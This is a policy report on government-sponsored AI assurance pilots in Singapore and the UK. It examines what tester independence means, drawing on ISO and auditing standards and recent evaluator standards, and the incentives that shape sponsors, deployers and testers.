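# Independence and incentives in government-sponsored AI assurance pilots

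## How government AI assurance pilots work

AI assurance means measuring and reporting whether an AI system works as claimed and is acceptably safe. Since 2024, several governments have run assurance pilots, which are voluntary, time-limited programmes where companies and public bodies submit AI systems for testing. Officials use them to learn how to test such systems, find out where their rules fit badly, or help a testing industry grow. The programmes are small. Singapore's had covered 30 systems by May 2026, and the British ones have covered fewer.

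A test from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran in the spring of 2025, illustrates how these pilots work. Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had a tool that used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise doctors' reports on colonoscopies and the laboratory examination of the tissue. The tool also recommended follow-up according to American clinical guidelines. The hospital hoped eventually to use it without a person checking every summary. It already scored the quality of the summaries automatically, but did not know how far to trust the scores.

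Softserve, a consulting and software firm, tested the tool. According to AI Verify Foundation's case study *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the firm tested the tool's extraction of facts and its recommendations separately. It compared eight facts that the tool had extracted from each report, such as the number of polyps, with the answers that the hospital's specialists had marked as correct. It then compared the tool's recommendation with the specialists' and checked it against the guidelines, which Softserve had rewritten as a short computer program. The tests covered about 100 anonymised past reports and took the two teams about 30 hours.

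The accuracy figures are confidential to the hospital and Softserve, but the case study does give some lessons about method. The tool sometimes reached the right recommendation from a wrong fact, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. A tester who looked only at the final recommendation would have missed the error. Softserve and the hospital also acknowledge that 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports. A tool that gets 3% of reports wrong would still get through a random sample of 100 without an error about one time in twenty, and the hospital put this sample together itself.

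Each party here has a counterpart in the other programmes. The *sponsor* is the government body, or its subsidiary, that sets up and runs the pilot. In Singapore, that means the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation (AIVF). The *deployer* is the organisation whose application is tested, whether it built the application or only uses it. In this case, it is the hospital. The *tester* carries out the tests, and in this case it is Softserve. These roles can overlap. Changi is a public hospital, and its tool ran on a platform developed by Open Government Products, a Singapore government team, so the state was on both the sponsor's and the deployer's side. Softserve also worked out the test method with the hospital.

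### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

Softserve's work was testing in the plain sense: running a system on chosen inputs and measuring what comes out. An audit is an examination of an organisation's records, controls and conduct against a set of criteria. An auditor at Changi might have asked who approved the tool, whether staff logged its mistakes and what they did about them, and could have finished without ever running it. (Writers on AI sometimes use "audit" for testing as well.)

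Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, process or person meets a stated requirement. Someone must first write the requirement and set the level needed to pass. Accreditation is a statement by a higher body that a tester or certifier is competent and, in most schemes, impartial.

In October 2026, Singapore's AIVF accredited its first five AI testing firms. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes the evaluations they went through as technical, operational and financial. The accreditation lasts one year and covers specific testing skills. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive stressed that accreditation does not qualify a firm to test every type of AI system. A deployer that hires one of the five has some evidence about the firm, but none yet about its own application. People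 often use "accredit" and "certify" loosely, which makes announcements easy to misread. For example, GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) is about this same accreditation scheme.

A pilot usually includes testing but not the other parts of assurance, such as process audits and certification. Singapore's rules required technical testing and excluded checks of "process compliance", which make up much of an auditor's work. They set no minimum performance level for applications, so there was no standard to certify against. A pilot also differs from ordinary private testing, in which a company hires a tester itself. In a pilot, the sponsor decides who may take part, often introduces the parties to each other, and expects something it can publish in return.

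### Singapore's pilot and Sandbox

IMDA and AIVF launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and presented its results on 29 May, when IMDA published *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025). The pilot brought together 17 deployers and 16 testers from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. AIVF matched some deployers with testers, while others had already found each other. Two applications had two testers each, and one testing firm gave advice without taking on a deployer.

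All 17 applications used generative AI, models that produce text or other content. They included Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients of the bank Standard Chartered, a coding assistant, a fact-checker for scams and a program that screens job candidates. Twelve served users inside an organisation and five served customers or citizens. The AI Verify Foundation counts 16 as in production, though seven of those were trial versions or open only to a limited group. Five of the deployers had built their application for business clients, so "deployer" has to include builders too.

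Besides its rule on process compliance, the foundation required that the application use at least one LLM or similar model and be live or on its way to going live. The test had to cover the whole application, not just the model, and the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. The sponsors wanted to know how the deployer saw its risks, how the tester turned those risks into tests, and what went wrong along the way, but they did not ask to see the results.

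A typical test took the two teams 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Choosing what to measure took up much of that time, and most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. That is enough to find common faults but provides little evidence about rare ones. The pilot's report understates how many cases are needed to find rare faults. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the tester Guardrails AI estimates that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. If each prompt is an independent trial, 10,000 prompts would catch such a failure only about 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. Only two testers, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, worked with tens of thousands of cases or more.

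The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It has no closing date and is a pilot only in that each test is short and voluntary. A deployer or testing firm expresses interest, and the sponsors assess the submission and introduce possible partners. The partners agree terms between themselves, finish testing within three months and provide a case study for publication. Testing takes place on the deployer's or tester's systems, as Singapore does not provide a sealed environment for running risky code, which is what "sandbox" means in software engineering.

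Entry is also a little harder than it was. IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a guide for applicants, asks that each new test add to what the sponsors already know, for example by covering an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) or an industry that the pilot did not reach. Testers can start from IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines whose first version covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Deployers don't have to follow the kit, but IMDA wants them to explain why if they leave parts out.

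GovInsider reported that the programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That count starts in February 2025, so it appears to include the pilot's 17. If so, the Sandbox had added about 13 in its first ten months, a slower pace than the pilot's. The AI Verify Foundation's web page for the Sandbox still showed 30 at the start of December 2026.

### The AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run its AI Airlock since spring 2024. The agency calls it a regulatory sandbox, in which companies work through a new product with the regulator, and the regulator learns where its rules don't fit well. The programme covers AI systems with a medical purpose, which British law treats as medical devices.

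About 40 applicants came forward for the pilot phase during a two-week window in the autumn of 2024. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how two members of the programme's staff reviewed each application. They shortlisted nine and chose five, one of which dropped out when the company became insolvent. The remaining four finished in March 2025:

- Philips worked on 4,000 artificial radiology reports that an LLM had written, to see how one might judge the quality of such data and whether a second LLM could do the judging.
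- AutoMedica put 436 medical questions to its SmartGuideline product, which looks up passages in official clinical guidelines before it answers. The MHRA reports no invented answers, against 23 from a model without the look-up.
- OncoFlow explored ways of explaining the output of a cancer-care tool to different kinds of reader.
- Newton's Tree tried out a monitoring system for other companies' medical AI at two hospital sites, on 180 reports, and at one of them found clinicians relying too heavily on the AI.

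"Testing" has a wider meaning here than in Singapore. The MHRA distinguishes three settings. In a *simulation*, regulators, clinicians, lawyers and engineers discuss a problem, without necessarily running the software. A *virtual* test puts real or artificial data through the system. In a *real-world* test, the system works alongside doctors in a hospital, but nobody uses its output to decide on a patient's care. The programme's basic design doesn't include a separate tester like Softserve. The manufacturer and an MHRA case manager draw up the test plan with outside experts. In the pilot, manufacturers supplied the environments for the virtual tests, and applicants who wanted a virtual or real-world test had to bring their own data.

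The second phase drew 51 applications and took seven candidates. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) dates the phase from April 2025 to March 2026, while the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page puts its completion in May. The technologies included a note-taker for consultations, a weight-management assistant, a detector of genetic eye disease and a tool that summarises hospital stays. The summarising tool came from NHS England, part of the public health service, so here too the state was both deployer and sponsor. At least two of the seven, the weight-management and eye-disease tools, were tested only through simulation, which meant a structured discussion among experts.

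A third phase opened for applications on 6 October 2026. It focuses on monitoring devices already in use, and the MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November, as it announced in *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The health department is providing £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026). On 23 November the MHRA added a separate Airlock for mental-health products, which it runs with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS.

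### AI Live Testing

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of British banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its AI Live Testing programme is for firms that are ready to use an AI system in real markets. Firms that are still experimenting go to a separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox. In September 2025, the FCA published its response to a consultation on AI Live Testing, and applications for the first cohort closed.

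The FCA (2025) named seven participants in the first cohort: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of their systems dealt with ordinary customers, for instance by giving financial advice, helping people resolve debts or handling complaints. The following spring, the FCA (2026) announced a second cohort of eight: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Scottish Widows again, now listed under its parent, Lloyds Banking Group. They began testing in April 2026 and are due to finish by the end of the year. Their uses of AI include detecting money laundering and letting an AI agent make payments on a customer's behalf.

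In this programme, the sponsor supplies the testing specialist. The FCA's technical partner for both cohorts is Advai, a London company that sells automated AI testing. Advai was also one of the 16 testers in Singapore, where it attacked the scam fact-checker to see how the tool would fail. The FCA says it and Advai offer firms tailored support to "develop, assess and deploy" AI. This is broader than testing and means Advai helps firms with systems that it also helps to assess. In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that draws partly on Live Testing. Its evaluation of the programme is due in the first quarter of 2027.

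### Trying out tests and trying out rules

Singapore's sponsors are mainly trying out test methods. They wanted material for future technical standards and their own testing software, and a foundation for an assurance market. The MHRA is mainly trying out regulation. One of its selection criteria was that a product should present a regulatory challenge, so a device that fitted the existing rules neatly was less likely to be chosen. It learned from the Philips project, for example, that the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not define whether or how a manufacturer may use artificial data as evidence. The FCA's aims fall between the two. It helps firms work out how to evaluate and monitor their systems, and it hopes to learn how AI may change financial markets, but it has said that it will rely on its existing rules and avoid adding new ones for AI.

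Programmes in other countries divide along the same line.

| Programme | Sponsor | How it works | What officials try out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), United States, announced in May 2024 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Developers submit applications. The institute evaluates them through model tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and trials with ordinary users | Test methods |
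| AI regulatory sandbox, Spain, under Royal Decree 817/2023 | The ministry responsible for digital policy | Companies assess their own systems against requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act, with guidance from officials | Regulation |

The purpose of a programme affects what its sponsor counts as a useful result. If an LLM invents a medical fact during an Airlock project, the MHRA wants to know which rule, if any, covers invented facts. If the same thing happens in Singapore, the sponsors want to know whether the tester's method caught it. Neither is asking whether that particular product should be on the market, and none of the three sponsors issues a certificate. IMDA tells applicants not to expect "regulatory certainty" even where a regulator takes part. The MHRA states that its Airlock reports are not formal guidance, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation of Live Testing as a programme,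 not of individual systems. Participants may still advertise that they took part, and Singapore lists the chance to "showcase" their effort as a reason to join. A customer who reads "tested in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox" on a company's website learns only that a test took place, and would have to ask the company for the result.

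## What independence means in testing

A customer who obtains a test result will want to know who produced it and what they stood to gain. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines three classes of testing by the tester's relationship to the product. In first-party testing, the supplier tests the product. In second-party testing, the tester has an interest in using the product, as a buyer does. In third-party testing, the tester is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

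A deployer, such as a bank testing its chatbot, is a first party if it built the system and a second party if it bought it. Softserve neither built nor used Changi General Hospital's summarising tool, so it was a third party, provided it had no other ties to the hospital.

ISO/IEC 17000 also separates independence from impartiality. It defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A testing firm can therefore be independent and still want a product to pass.

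The EU's AI Act doesn't always require a third party to assess high-risk AI. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, describes two assessment routes in its guide to the Act. Under Annex VI the provider assesses its own system, and under Annex VII an outside body does.

### Rules for auditors, laboratories and inspectors

Financial auditors have the most developed definition of independence. The international code of ethics for accountants divides it into two parts. *Independence of mind* means that auditors reach their conclusions free of influences that would compromise their professional judgement. *Independence in appearance* means that they avoid circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that their judgement was compromised. Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so the rules mostly concern things an outsider could see, such as shareholdings,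 family ties and other services sold to the client. The code lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review (checking one's own earlier work), advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation.

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues for applying the accountants' rules to AI. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, objects to efforts to redefine independence when accountants have spent decades on the question. It points to ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. That standard fits an engagement that ends in a formal opinion for someone else to rely on, and the pilots seldom produce one.

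Laboratories have a looser rule, which a manufacturer's own laboratory can meet. Under the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including any from its ownership, staff, finances or contracts, and show how it removes or reduces each one.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products, is stricter. A certifier may not design, make, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, or give its clients consultancy on them. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision. The standard may be stricter partly because customers usually have to take a certificate on trust, whereas a second laboratory can repeat a measurement.

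Inspection bodies come in grades. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 recognises three:

- Type A is a third party. Neither the body nor the company it belongs to may design, supply, own, use or maintain the kind of item it inspects.
- Type B is a separate unit inside an organisation that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that organisation.
- Type C may itself design or supply such items and also sell inspections to others, if it keeps the two kinds of work apart.

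Bodies in all three grades can gain accreditation, so an accredited inspector is not necessarily an outsider. AI testing has no widely used equivalent of these grades, although it has many bodies that would fit each one.

### Five parts that can come apart

These rules deal at length with who owns a tester and what else it sells, but less with problems that are acute in AI, where the company under test often controls the only access to the system. A tester can have one part of independence and lack the others, so for the pilots it is useful to separate five: ownership, income, choice of tests, access to the system, and control of the report.

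METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 (METR 2026). METR took no payment for it, but much of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR added a small number of its own tests, for which it had ten business days' access to the model. It then drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text. METR was therefore financially independent of Anthropic in this assessment, but much less independent in its access and its reporting.

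Two months later, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time with far deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note on redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where they depended on the missing material. There is a tradeoff here between access and control of the report, because a company that shares more non-public information with an evaluator has more to remove afterwards.

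Evaluators can depend on a developer for access as well as for income. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator who will need access again next year therefore has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence partly as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Embedded work is hard to reconcile with this definition, because the evaluator depends on the company for every file it reads. A legal right of access would ease the problem. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission's evaluations include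 access to model weights and any level of access that a provider gives its own employees.

The choice of tests matters because a tester who only reruns the company's own tests can catch false reporting but will miss whatever those tests miss. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore distinguishes "confirmation" of a developer's evaluations from outside work that uses its own methods.

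### Singapore's external-party rule

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot set only one condition relevant to independence, which was that the tester had to be a different organisation from the builder and the deployer. The AI Verify Foundation lists five ground rules, none of which covers common ownership, payment or other business between the tester and the builder or deployer.

The rule excluded first-party testing but required much less independence than the older standards expect of a third party. A tester with the same parent company as the deployer would have satisfied it, but would not have qualified as a Type A inspection body. A consultancy that had advised on an application without building it could also have tested it, which ISO/IEC 17065 would make difficult for a certifier. PwC tested applications at two banks, Standard Chartered and UOB. Its network sells tax, audit and consulting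 services, and before an audit it would have to check what else it was selling to the client. The pilot's rules gave no one a reason to make a similar check before testing, though nothing suggests that either relationship was improper.

The rule also did not say how deployers and testers should be paired. Some pairs chose each other and the foundation matched the rest. A deployer that picks its own tester may pick a firm it already knows and expects to get on with, which accountants would call a familiarity threat. Matching by the foundation weakens that tie but gives the tester a reason to stay on good terms with the foundation, which now accredits testing firms.

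A loose rule was defensible for the sponsors' purpose, which was to learn about methods. They sought no access to the results, and a stricter rule might have kept out firms with useful experience. But "external" meant "not in-house" in this pilot, and anyone who reads it as "independent" would be mistaken.

### Recent standards for AI evaluators

Evaluators of the most advanced models have tried to write a more demanding standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, has produced AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, helped write AEF-1 and has described how it complies. It sometimes asks developers to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which in its public reports. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business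 information before publication but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

A second proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and industry. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, though they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research,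 and so have a stake in the demand for them.

| Part of independence | Singapore's pilot | AEF-1 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Tester is a different organisation from the builder and the deployer | Provider has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Auditor is a genuine third party, free of commercial and political influence |
| Income | No condition | Evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest | Disclosure is compulsory, and researchers look for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit |
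| Choice of tests | Tests are technical and cover the whole application | Evaluator decides the methods | Auditor sets its own metrics and criteria |
| Access | No condition | Sufficient for the evaluation | Deep and secure, in proportion to the level of assurance |
| Report | No condition on who writes it | Evaluator controls the analysis and describes its methods and results openly | Report has a standard structure, and the company may correct factual errors |

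*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) sharply criticizes AEF-1, pointing out that its checklist covers only evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on simultaneous employment was still no. Readers could learn about the talks from METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman links to, but not from the answer to the checklist question.

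He also notes that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling its assessor but doesn't bar that company's competitors from doing so. OpenAI announced the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the arrangement. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The EU's AI Act is stricter, requiring the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems to be independent of the provider's competitors too.

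The gap over recent and future jobs seems the most serious of these, partly because other fields have an easy and familiar fix for it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the broader charge that the forum's members are tied to the AI industry through shared donors and staff who move back and forth. Its examples establish these ties but include no case of an evaluator changing a finding because of one.

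The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more than AEF-1 does. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has over 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the company, and calls for funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. In Europe, the AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

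### Four hard cases

*A government pays a tester that also sells to the companies it tests.* Advai is close to this position, as it is the FCA's technical partner in AI Live Testing and also sells AI testing to companies. So was Scale AI, which the US AI Safety Institute chose as an outside evaluator of models while Scale's main business was supplying AI developers with training data. Such a firm is a third party under ISO/IEC 17000 as long as it did not supply the system and does not use it. Under the accountants' code, self-interest would be a concern, because the firm may later want to sell to the company it is testing. It matters a lot whether the firm already sells to that company or only to similar ones. The forum's letter would forbid the first if the business was significant. A firm's position can also change, as Scale's did in June 2025 when Meta, a leading AI developer, bought 49%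 of it. This gave Meta's rivals good reason to object to being tested by Scale.

A tester that works for free in the hope of a later contract passes every rule about fees, since it has none to disclose. It may still be under more pressure than a paid tester, because a firm with a signed fixed-fee contract gets its money whatever it finds, while the unpaid tester has yet to win a contract. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about AEF-1, which he says cannot deal with the prospect of future access. Banning testers from selling to the same deployer for a year or two would help, but it would conflict with one of the Singapore pilot's stated aims, which was to lay the foundations of an assurance market. The sponsors wanted deployers to see the value of outside testing and go on to buy it, so the hope of a contract was part of the design.

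A regulator may test a product that it wants people to adopt. It has no shares in the company, needs no fee from it, and can usually demand information, but its support for adoption could bias its testing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents assurance as a way to "drive adoption" of AI, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), to which nine countries and the EU belong, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption.

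A general wish for adoption need not bias a test, since a product that fails in public sets adoption back. The conflict of interest is greater when the state wants one particular product to succeed. NHS England's tool for summarising hospital stays went through the MHRA's AI Airlock, so one part of the state was examining a product that another part had a direct interest in using. This is second-party testing if the state counts as a single organisation, and third-party testing if the MHRA counts separately. The ISO definition doesn't settle which view is right, and *Frontier AI Auditing* would add the question of whether ministers could pressure the MHRA.

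Singapore's rule would exclude an in-house team even if it had a legal right to publish, and ISO/IEC 17020 would probably class the team as Type B. Yet such a team may know the system better than any outside tester, and nobody can edit its report, a protection METR lacked for its summary of Mythos 5.1. But the employer still owns the team, sets its budget, decides who gets promoted and can leave it too short of staff to run tests that might produce awkward results. The right to publish does not help if those tests are never run. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which in-house auditors expose fewer secrets but raise more doubts about independence.

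Readers have little reason to doubt an in-house testing team when it publishes a serious fault, because doing so goes against its employer's interest. But when the team publishes a clean result, readers can't tell whether the product is sound or the team was cautious about reporting faults. A clean result from an outside tester is stronger evidence, provided the tester had enough access to find a fault.

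### The case for working closely

A drawback of strict independence is that outsiders know less about the system. The UK government reports that assurance firms name lack of information about AI systems as a barrier to their work. Their clients hold back information out of commercial caution, because they put delivering the product first, or because they are unaware of the risks. Even an arm's-length audit needs the client's help. According to comments collected by the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, outside auditors examine logs and records left by the company's own earlier assessments.

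In Singapore, the deployers knew what could go wrong in their own settings. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about answers that might offend local religious and racial sensitivities. Standard Chartered was concerned with the rules on investment advice. A tester using a standard set of questions might have missed both concerns. Softserve could not have scored the hospital's summaries without specialists to mark the correct answers.

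It is plausible that testers find more faults when they work with the deployer, but the pilots offer little proof. To test this, someone would have to examine the same application twice, once with the deployer's help and once without, and compare the faults found. Singapore's pilot was not set up that way. Two testers examined Changi Airport's chatbot, but their results cannot provide this comparison because PRISM Eval probed it for unsafe content while Guardrails AI simulated a wider range of conversations.

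The argument for having testers work closely with deployers is strongest when the deployer wants to find faults and can fix them, and when nobody else will rely on the result. A hospital deciding whether to keep a human check on its summaries is better served by a tester who works alongside its specialists than by one who keeps a distance. The argument is much weaker when a patient, a customer or a regulator has to rely on the test, because they do not benefit if the tester and deployer find a fault and keep it to themselves. It also fails when the deployer has overlooked a risk, because a tester who takes the list of risks from the deployer will not test for that one.

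An evaluator can still work closely with a developer or deployer without being controlled by it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) favours deep access to a developer's staff and systems, but warns that too much developer control over the evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. A deployer can explain its business, supply data and correct mistakes of fact without choosing every test or approving the report. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and checks whether models do worse on those than on the ones it has shared. At Changi, Softserve could have picked the 100 reports while the specialists still marked the correct answers, but the hospital would have had to give an outside firm access to more of its records.

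## What governments, companies and testers want from a pilot

How closely a tester can safely work with a deployer depends on what each hopes to gain, and on what the sponsor hopes to gain from both. The programmes' documents describe these motives fairly openly. Most are invitations or progress reports, so they give the motives that the parties are willing to make public, but even these can interfere with an honest test.

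### Sponsors

Singapore's sponsors see testing as a means to the adoption of generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the main report on the pilot, argues that generative AI can do a great deal of good if organisations adopt it at scale. It says this requires applications far more reliable than the general-purpose models they are built on, and that work on model safety alone will not achieve that reliability. The goal of adoption is compatible with a bad result on one application, which the deployer can fix, but less compatible with the conclusion that a whole class of applications isn't ready.

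Besides helping with standards and an assurance market, the pilot was meant to produce ideas for makers of testing software. The foundation is one of them, with a testing platform called Moonshot. Moonshot is open source, so the foundation is probably interested in its use, not sales. Testers in the Sandbox can choose other tools, but IMDA asks them to explain their choice if one of IMDA's own tools does the same job.

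The pilot also has an industrial aim. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), the launch statement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, lists growth in "local and international third-party AI assurance markets" among the pilot's purposes. IMDA has been working towards a partial subsidy for deployers in the Sandbox, and one criterion is that the testing happens in Singapore.

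The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hopes the country's AI assurance market will grow. In its roadmap, DSIT values the market at £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024 and predicts that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The forecast holds only "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", and it covers the whole market, of which third-party firms are a relatively small part. DSIT also acknowledges in the roadmap that the quality of the assurance being sold is currently unclear. It is putting £11 million into new assurance methods and may use some of it to try them out at the government's AI Adoption Hubs.

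The case for assurance is somewhat circular, since assurance is supposed to speed up adoption and the assurance market will reach its forecast size only if adoption speeds up. A ministry that believes this case has a reason to prefer pilots with reassuring results. It also has a reason to want honest pilots, because customers will eventually stop paying for tests that never find anything. The second reason seems weaker in practice, because a bad headline hurts the officials running a pilot now, while a loss of trust in the assurance industry would take years to show.

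The MHRA's incentives are more mixed. One of its four objectives for the AI Airlock pilot was "to secure future year funding streams". The others were to investigate regulatory problems using real products, to recommend changes to the rules, and to have the programme evaluated. The pilot's money comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, of which the MHRA is an agency, and the government wants the NHS to be the most AI-enabled care system in the world. According to the MHRA, the government's plan for reforming regulation includes "challenging risk aversion". But a medicines regulator takes much of the blame when an unsafe device reaches patients. That gives the MHRA a stronger motive for caution than IMDA had, because IMDA's pilot did not decide what may be sold.

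### Deployers and testers

According to IMDA's guide for applicants, deployers can expect publicity, guidance on what to test and how, introductions to testers and some funding. Testers can try their product or method on a real application, meet potential customers, contribute to emerging standards and demonstrate their capabilities. IMDA also warns deployers that a tester who has already worked for free may want the Sandbox to lead to paid business.

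Influence over standards may be worth more to a tester than a single contract. A firm that sells automated scoring of chatbot answers gains if a future standard calls for it and loses if the standard requires human experts. No published evidence shows that a tester has skewed Singapore's pilot in its own favor, and standards writers benefit from the experience of people who have run real tests. But testers have a stake in the lessons that sponsors collect from them.

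Participants in the Airlock pilot told evaluators that they had joined to learn about regulation, improve their own assurance processes and build "organisational legitimacy". Several also wanted to influence future rules. One said the work was "something we need to do anyway" and that the programme helped it focus its time. After the pilot, participants listed a higher public profile among its benefits.

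Legitimacy probably matters most to little-known companies, and most applicants are small. In the pilot, 30 of the 39 applicants in the MHRA's breakdown by size were companies with 50 employees or fewer. In the second phase, micro and small companies made up 76% of applications. One successful applicant makes Octopath, an AI tool for analysing tissue images. Its entry in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* describes participation as "critical" to solving its regulatory problems.

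Publicity from a pilot can benefit both the government and the companies. When the MHRA announced new money for the Airlock in April 2026, its press release quoted the chief executive of Tortus AI, one of the companies then in the programme, calling the extension "fantastic news". The announcement gave Tortus publicity and the MHRA an endorsement from a participant. This isn't improper, but it gives them little reason to say in public that the tests went badly.

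A deployer has a strong private reason to want a thorough test, because it will face complaints, and perhaps lawsuits, if its application fails in use. So it may want the tester to find every problem while keeping most of the findings from the public.

### What taking part is worth

The best evidence on the benefits of taking part comes from an older programme, the sandbox the FCA set up in 2015 for young financial technology companies. Firms tested products on a limited number of customers under the FCA's supervision, and a case officer guided them through the rules. By July 2019, 375 firms had applied and the FCA had accepted 118, in five cohorts.

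In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) measured how entering the sandbox affected firms' ability to raise money. They compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. The FCA had picked both groups for their promise, so a simple comparison with other fintechs would have been misleading. After excluding large companies and those with poor data, they followed 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019.

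Entering the sandbox raised a firm's chance of getting new capital in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average chance of 6.1%. The amount of capital rose by about 15%, or $700,000 at the average deal size. A second comparison matched 54 of the firms with 158 similar fintechs that never entered, and the increase was again about 15%. By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the matched firms.

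The 15% figure is less reliable than the estimated increase in the chance of raising money. In about 94% of quarters, a firm raised nothing. To keep these zeros, the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the resulting percentage depend partly on the unit of currency. They report that other ways of handling the zeros gave similar results.

The most interesting finding for AI pilots is that firms were already raising more in the first quarter after entry. The effect was strongest within the first year. The tests lasted six months, so some investors were responding before a final test report existed. Cornelli and colleagues think that the FCA's supervision and advice reassured investors who knew little about the firms. As evidence, they found larger effects for small and young firms, and for foreign and first-time investors. They also accept that selection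 itself may serve as a "stamp of approval".

Even with this design, it is hard to be sure that the sandbox caused the increase. A firm might apply when its product is nearly ready, or delay a funding round until it has been accepted, and either would make the sandbox look more effective than it was. The matched comparison could account only for characteristics such as age, location and industry, but the FCA's staff saw much more when they chose firms. The survival figures seem especially open to this objection, because a regulator that picks well-prepared firms will tend to pick ones that would have survived anyway. The study covers too short a period to show whether customers benefited.

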